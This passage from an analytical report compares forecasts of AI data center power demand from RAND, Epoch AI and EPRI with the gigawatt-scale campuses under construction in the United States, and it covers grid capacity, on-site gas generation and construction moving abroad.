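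Data center investment has become too large for companies to fund from their own balance sheets, so the IEA expects construction to depend on capital markets and investors' expectations of returns. If investors lost confidence, companies would cut chip orders and construction at about the same time, which could end the exponential growth faster than any equipment shortage.

### Demand on the American grid

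AI is still a small part of the load on the American grid. Peak demand in the lower 48 states reached a record 760 GW on July 29, 2025, according to Niskanen Center's *The arithmetic of availability*. If half of the world's 30 GW of AI capacity is in the United States, that is 15 GW, or 2% of the peak. The country's total electricity use has risen by just over 4% since November 2022, more than it grew in the previous 15 years, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

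Load forecasts are far steeper. In 2022, American utilities expected peak demand to grow by 24 GW over five years. By 2025, the five-year forecast was 166 GW, with about 90 GW linked to data centers, according to Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025). No public utility forecast tracks AI separately. Berkeley Lab's comparison with the latest assessment by NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, implies that total US electricity use will rise by about a third between 2024 and 2030. Forecasters in Texas expect the state's use to more than double between 2025 and 2035.

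These forecasts partly reflect connection requests, including duplicates for the same project, and many of the requested data centers will never open. AEP Ohio, a utility, introduced stricter requirements for data center applicants in 2025, and its queue fell from 30 GW to 13 GW, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers that do open use only around 50% of their interconnection capacity on average, because operators want spare capacity for equipment failures and maintenance. Data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, an average draw of 22 GW, which would require about 44 GW of connections at that rate.

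Forecasts of electricity demand can affect prices before the demand arrives. Wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data center construction. Ostrovsky notes that some observers blame the regional grid operator's flawed forecasts more than actual demand. Texas also has many new data centers, but its pricing relies less on forecasts and its prices rose much less.

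### Whether the American grid can supply the power

Other RAND researchers expect the United States to gain about 82 GW of dependable power capacity by 2030, according to TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026). About 33 GW of that would be on the grid and 49 GW behind the meter, meaning on customers' own sites. Developers plan to build far more, about 151 GW on the grid and 149 GW behind the meter, but RAND subtracts projects that will probably fail and plants that will retire, and adjusts for reliability. Most of the planned grid capacity is in Texas, and some other regions could lose more to retirements than they gain.

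The estimate appears to come from *Assessing the United States' Additional AI Power Capacity by 2030* (van Soest, Park and colleagues, 2025). Pilz, Mahmood and Heim are not listed as authors, so it is separate RAND research rather than an update of their forecast.

If half of RAND's 327 GW were in the United States, AI there would need about 150 GW more than it had at the end of 2025. The expected 82 GW would cover just over half of that, even if AI used all of it. But the utilities also forecast that other customers' peak demand will grow by 76 GW.

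RAND has also examined how policy could increase the supply. RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) estimates that reforms could unlock 92 to 297 GW of additional capacity by 2030:

| Reform | Additional capacity (GW) |
|---|---|
| Faster and fuller use of grid connections | 65 to 130 |
| More use of backup and on-site generation | 11 to 106 |
| Faster permits | 16 to 54 |
| Better use of existing transmission lines | 0 to 7 or more |

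The total range is the sum of these four, but RAND also found that the barriers interact. Faster permits, for instance, achieve little if new plants then wait years for a grid connection. Reaching the upper end would require all four sets of reforms to succeed within about four years. Equipment may be a further obstacle, since RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* identifies vulnerabilities in the supply of critical electrical components. RAND's *To Meet AI Energy Demands* (2025) argues for concentrating on the existing grid for now, because key upgrades will take at least a decade.

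The 82 GW estimate assumes data centers can't reduce their load when the grid is under strain. But Ostrovsky cites a calculation that the grid could recover 76 GW of spare capacity if data centers partly shut down at peak times, cutting their annual electricity use by 0.25%. This is difficult for training, which needs steady power, and Ostrovsky points out that if it were easy, data centers would already be doing it.

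## The single-site forecast against the campuses being built

RAND also forecast that training could require up to 1 GW at a single location by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030. A campus passed 1 GW in 2026, about two years early. No campus under construction is close to 8 GW, but the largest could reach it by the end of 2030 without growing as fast as they have so far.

### Other forecasts for single sites

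Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the largest training run of 2030 would need 6 GW and that one campus could get 1 to 5 GW by then. The low end was based on Amazon's contract for 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the high end on the 5 GW campus that OpenAI and Microsoft were reportedly considering. Epoch AI thought a single area was unlikely to supply more than 10 GW, roughly what all the data centers in Northern Virginia might need by then. RAND's 8 GW forecast is above the campus range because it is for the power training would need, not the power a site could supply.

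Epoch AI's 2025 study of AI supercomputers found that the leading systems' power needs had doubled every year. At that rate, the largest would need 9 GW in 2030, according to a summary quoted by Human Progress.

EPRI and Epoch AI forecast in August 2025 that the largest training runs would draw 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. They calculated growth in power from three other growth rates:

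growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in energy efficiency × growth in run length)

In EPRI's example, compute grows fourfold a year, efficiency improves by 40% and runs get 26% longer, so power grows by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26), or about 2.3. The forecast itself uses 4.2-fold growth in compute, efficiency gains of 33% to 52% and runs that lengthen by only 10% to 20% a year. Power therefore grows 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold a year, with a central estimate of 2.6.

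Power grows faster in this forecast than it has in the past mainly because training runs can't keep getting longer at the old rate. Many already last about 100 days, and a run that started later with better chips and algorithms would outperform one lasting more than 14 or 15 months. But EPRI acknowledges that the growth rates affect one another. If runs can't get longer, companies may accept slower growth in compute instead of building bigger clusters, and power would grow more slowly too.

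| Forecast | What it measures | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Power one campus could get | | 1 to 5 GW |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Largest training run | | about 6 GW |
| RAND, January 2025 | Training at one location | up to 1 GW | up to 8 GW |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Largest AI supercomputer | | about 9 GW |
| EPRI and Epoch AI, August 2025 | Largest training run | 1 to 2 GW | 4 to 16 GW |

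RAND's 8 GW is a typical extrapolation, well within EPRI's range of 4 to 16 GW. But as with the total forecast, the agreement is weak evidence because all of these figures draw on Epoch AI's work.

### The first gigawatt campuses

The largest AI data center in early November 2026 was Anthropic and Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 MW of IT power (power for computing hardware alone). Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts Colossus 2 in Memphis second at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, third at 824 MW. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate to 1,246 MW for Colossus 2, which xAI built and SpaceXAI now owns.

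Facility power, which includes cooling, reached 1 GW sooner. Epoch AI generally assumes that facility power at Amazon's sites is 1.2 times IT power. On that assumption, New Carlisle passed 1 GW in March 2026, when its IT power rose to 910 MW. That was well over a year ahead of RAND's forecast, even if "by 2028" means the start of that year.

Epoch AI had expected this to happen slightly sooner. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) listed five campuses as likely to pass 1 GW of facility power during 2026. Epoch AI's current estimates, with its usual ratios applied, put New Carlisle past 1 GW in March instead of January, Colossus 2 in June instead of February, and Abilene in November instead of July. Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio, expected in May, and Microsoft's Fairwater campus near Atlanta, expected in March, still appear to be below 1 GW.

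### How Epoch AI estimates a site's power

AI chips give off so much heat that most large data centers have cooling equipment outside or on the roof, where satellites can photograph it. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, researchers count the cooling units and their fans, then estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of similar products. To get IT power, they divide the total by a factor that accounts for heat from other equipment. Permits for backup generators provide a check, because companies often install enough generators to cover a site's peak load.

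When Epoch AI knows the number of chips, it multiplies that number by the server power per chip and adds 14% for other computing equipment. This method is more reliable, but companies rarely publish the numbers it requires. Colossus 2 is an exception. A SpaceX stock market filing describes successive groups of servers that together need at least 830 MW, and adding 14% gives the 946 MW in the November ranking.

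Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle could easily have anywhere from 740 to 1,450 MW. If the errors for New Carlisle and Colossus 2 are independent, there is about a 10% chance that neither has 1 GW of IT power.

The cooling model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of reference values from other evidence, but this is a generous test because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same data. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated an implausible 1.5 GW for a single building.

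Images also can't show whether the chips inside a finished building are running. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put Abilene's operating capacity at 0.6 GW. Five days later, a post by Oracle, which owns the chips there, implied that only 200 MW of IT capacity was running, or about 0.3 GW with cooling. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the correction.

### Why a campus is not a training run

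A company can divide a campus among many jobs and customers. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding-tool company Cursor. xAI trained its Grok 3 and Grok 4 models at the older Colossus 1, but in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all of that site's computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Epoch AI also estimated in 2025 that training took only roughly a third of AI power, with experiments and serving users each taking a similar share.

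The largest training runs EPRI could identify in 2025 were for Grok 3 and Grok 4, on a cluster with a peak capacity of around 150 MW. EPRI's forecast starts from about 100 MW in early 2025. At its growth rates, the largest run would need 450 to 750 MW at the end of 2026 and reach 1 GW during 2027. The biggest campuses therefore probably have more power capacity than any single run needs today. RAND's forecast is for power demand from training at one location, and there is no public evidence that training alone has used 1 GW anywhere.

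### How fast campuses must grow to reach 8 GW

RAND's figures imply that the largest site's power would grow eightfold between 2028 and 2030, doubling every eight months. Because the first gigawatt came early, campuses now have about four years for the same growth.

The largest campus on Epoch AI's list is Fairwater in Wisconsin, which is due to reach 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. The table shows how quickly the record would have to double to reach that level and then 8 GW by the end of 2030. The doubling time depends on the starting point, so the table uses both the November leader and the later estimate for Colossus 2.

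| Target | Doubling time from New Carlisle (1,037 MW) | Doubling time from Colossus 2 (1,246 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,263 MW of IT power in May 2028 | 16 months | 20 months |
| 8 GW of IT power at the end of 2030 | 17 months | 18 months |
| 8 GW of facility power at the end of 2030 | 19 months | 22 months |

RAND's 8 GW probably includes cooling, as EPRI's figures do, so the last row is the fairest test. That row is based on an assumed ratio of facility power to IT power of 1.2 at New Carlisle and 1.4 at Colossus 2.

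All of these doubling times are much longer than the 10 months that Epoch AI found for the record between August 2024 and June 2026. If the record kept doubling every 10 months, a campus would have 8 GW of IT power in early 2029. But the three campuses due to set records in 2028 would each have only about half the power that the trend predicts, and Epoch AI's fit to the planned sites gives a doubling time of about 20 months. At that slower pace, starting from Colossus 2, the largest campus would reach 8 GW of facility power in the second half of 2030 and 8 GW of IT power in mid-2031.

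Epoch AI cautions that this is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the past trend rests on only six records. Its list also leaves out planned sites until construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely, so it mostly covers the next two or three years. The campuses it had tracked by November 2025 needed between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW, so construction may not yet have started on the campus that will be the largest in late 2030.

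Plans can also slip. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Fairwater in Wisconsin to be fully operational by September 2027, but it now expects that about eight months later. Announcements are a poor guide to what companies will build. Data Center Frontier has reported that Fermi America plans an 11 GW campus in Texas, but the largest project in Epoch AI's ranking is about a fifth of that size.

An 8 GW campus would need more power than the largest American power plant, the 6.8 GW Grand Coulee Dam, can generate. RAND's *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race* identifies the Rockport plant in Indiana as the most feasible single site for expanding the grid's supply by 2030, and estimates that it offers 4.2 GW. The campus would cost about $240 billion at Epoch AI's typical figure of $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. That is about a third of the capital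 spending the IEA expects from the largest technology companies in 2026.

### Training across several campuses

Companies may not need an 8 GW campus to train a model with 8 GW. Google has trained its Gemini models across data centers in separate metropolitan areas, and has reportedly built clusters that link sites 15 to 50 miles apart. The sites must frequently exchange updates to keep working on the same version of the model. EPRI considers such training possible in principle even over thousands of miles, but longer distances reduce efficiency and require a lot of fiber-optic cable.

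Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best-resourced American company could manage a distributed training run of about 8 GW by 2030, with a range of 2 to 45 GW. It assumed AI data centers in the United States would have 30 GW of capacity, and that one company would control a third of it and devote 80% of that share to one run. EPRI and Epoch AI later projected 50 GW for the United States, which would raise the estimate to 13 GW if the shares stayed the same.

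OpenAI's plans would allow something similar on a smaller scale. Its planned campus in Shackelford County, Texas, is just across the county line from the Abilene campus, and together the two would have 3.2 GW of facility power.

### Stargate and Colossus from announcement to operation

Stargate is a $500 billion data center project by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank that aims for 10 GW. The partners announced five more sites in September 2025, which brought planned capacity to 7 GW, according to Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025). By April 2026, Epoch AI counted seven American sites with more than 9 GW of planned facility power, most of it due by the end of 2028. Only Abilene was operating. Its eight buildings now have about 1.2 GW of facility power, roughly an eighth of the planned total.

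Project totals can make a single site look larger than it is. Constellation Research reported that Abilene could deliver 5.5 GW, more than four times what its eight buildings will need. Only one of those buildings was fully operational at the end of that month.

The table gives IT power at Abilene and Colossus 2, taken from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *Colossus 2* and later estimate for the Memphis site.

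| Date | Abilene (MW) | Colossus 2 (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| End of October 2025 | 103 | 239 |
| End of December 2025 | 206 | 239 |
| End of May 2026 | 412 | 490 |
| End of September 2026 | 618 | 946 |
| Latest estimate | 824 | 1,246 |
| Current plan | 824 | 1,531 (early 2027) |

Both sites grew about as much as their builders had planned, though a few months late. OpenAI had also planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW of facility power, but decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took over the adjacent 900 MW site, so one company's change of plan didn't necessarily reduce construction.

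### Whether power shortages pushed construction abroad

RAND feared that slow grid connections and permits would push construction abroad. Those delays have persisted, but companies building the largest campuses have mostly responded by generating their own power in the United States.

xAI put gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. The Colossus sites now have a 1.2 GW gas plant, according to the newsletter article *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. Abilene uses both on-site gas and the grid, and two more Stargate campuses, in Shackelford County and New Mexico, will run on gas plants of their own. Stargate's developers are building 6.8 GW of generation in all, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. The research firm also found that a third of planned American data centers would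 generate power on site, mostly from gas, as reported in E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*.

On-site power can cost more than grid power, but *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), an analysis of off-grid options across the continental United States, concludes that how soon power is available matters more than what it costs. But off-grid sites have to handle sudden changes in load themselves. During training, the power demand of each group of chips can change by thousands of watts within milliseconds, and demand changes in all the groups at the same time.

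Companies that want a grid connection still face delays. Texas has ordered an audit of every data center project seeking to connect, and BloombergNEF estimates that the audit affects nearly 50 GW of projects, Data Center World reports. On-site generation doesn't remove local opposition. Lordstown, Ohio, where Stargate has a site, has banned future data centers.

OpenAI is also adding capacity abroad. It will use Stargate UAE, a campus in the United Arab Emirates whose chips belong to the Emirati company G42. Epoch AI expected the first phase to open in December 2026 and the campus to have the computing power of about 2 million H100s by the start of 2028. That would be about twice Abilene's current level but only a tenth of what Epoch AI expects from the American Stargate sites.

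North America's share of the power in proposals for data centers over 100 MW fell from 80% in 2025 to 64% in the first half of 2026, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026), while the share of Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14% to 21%. This is the best evidence so far for RAND's warning, but many proposed data centers are never built, and demand from customers and governments in other countries could explain the shift just as well as American power shortages.
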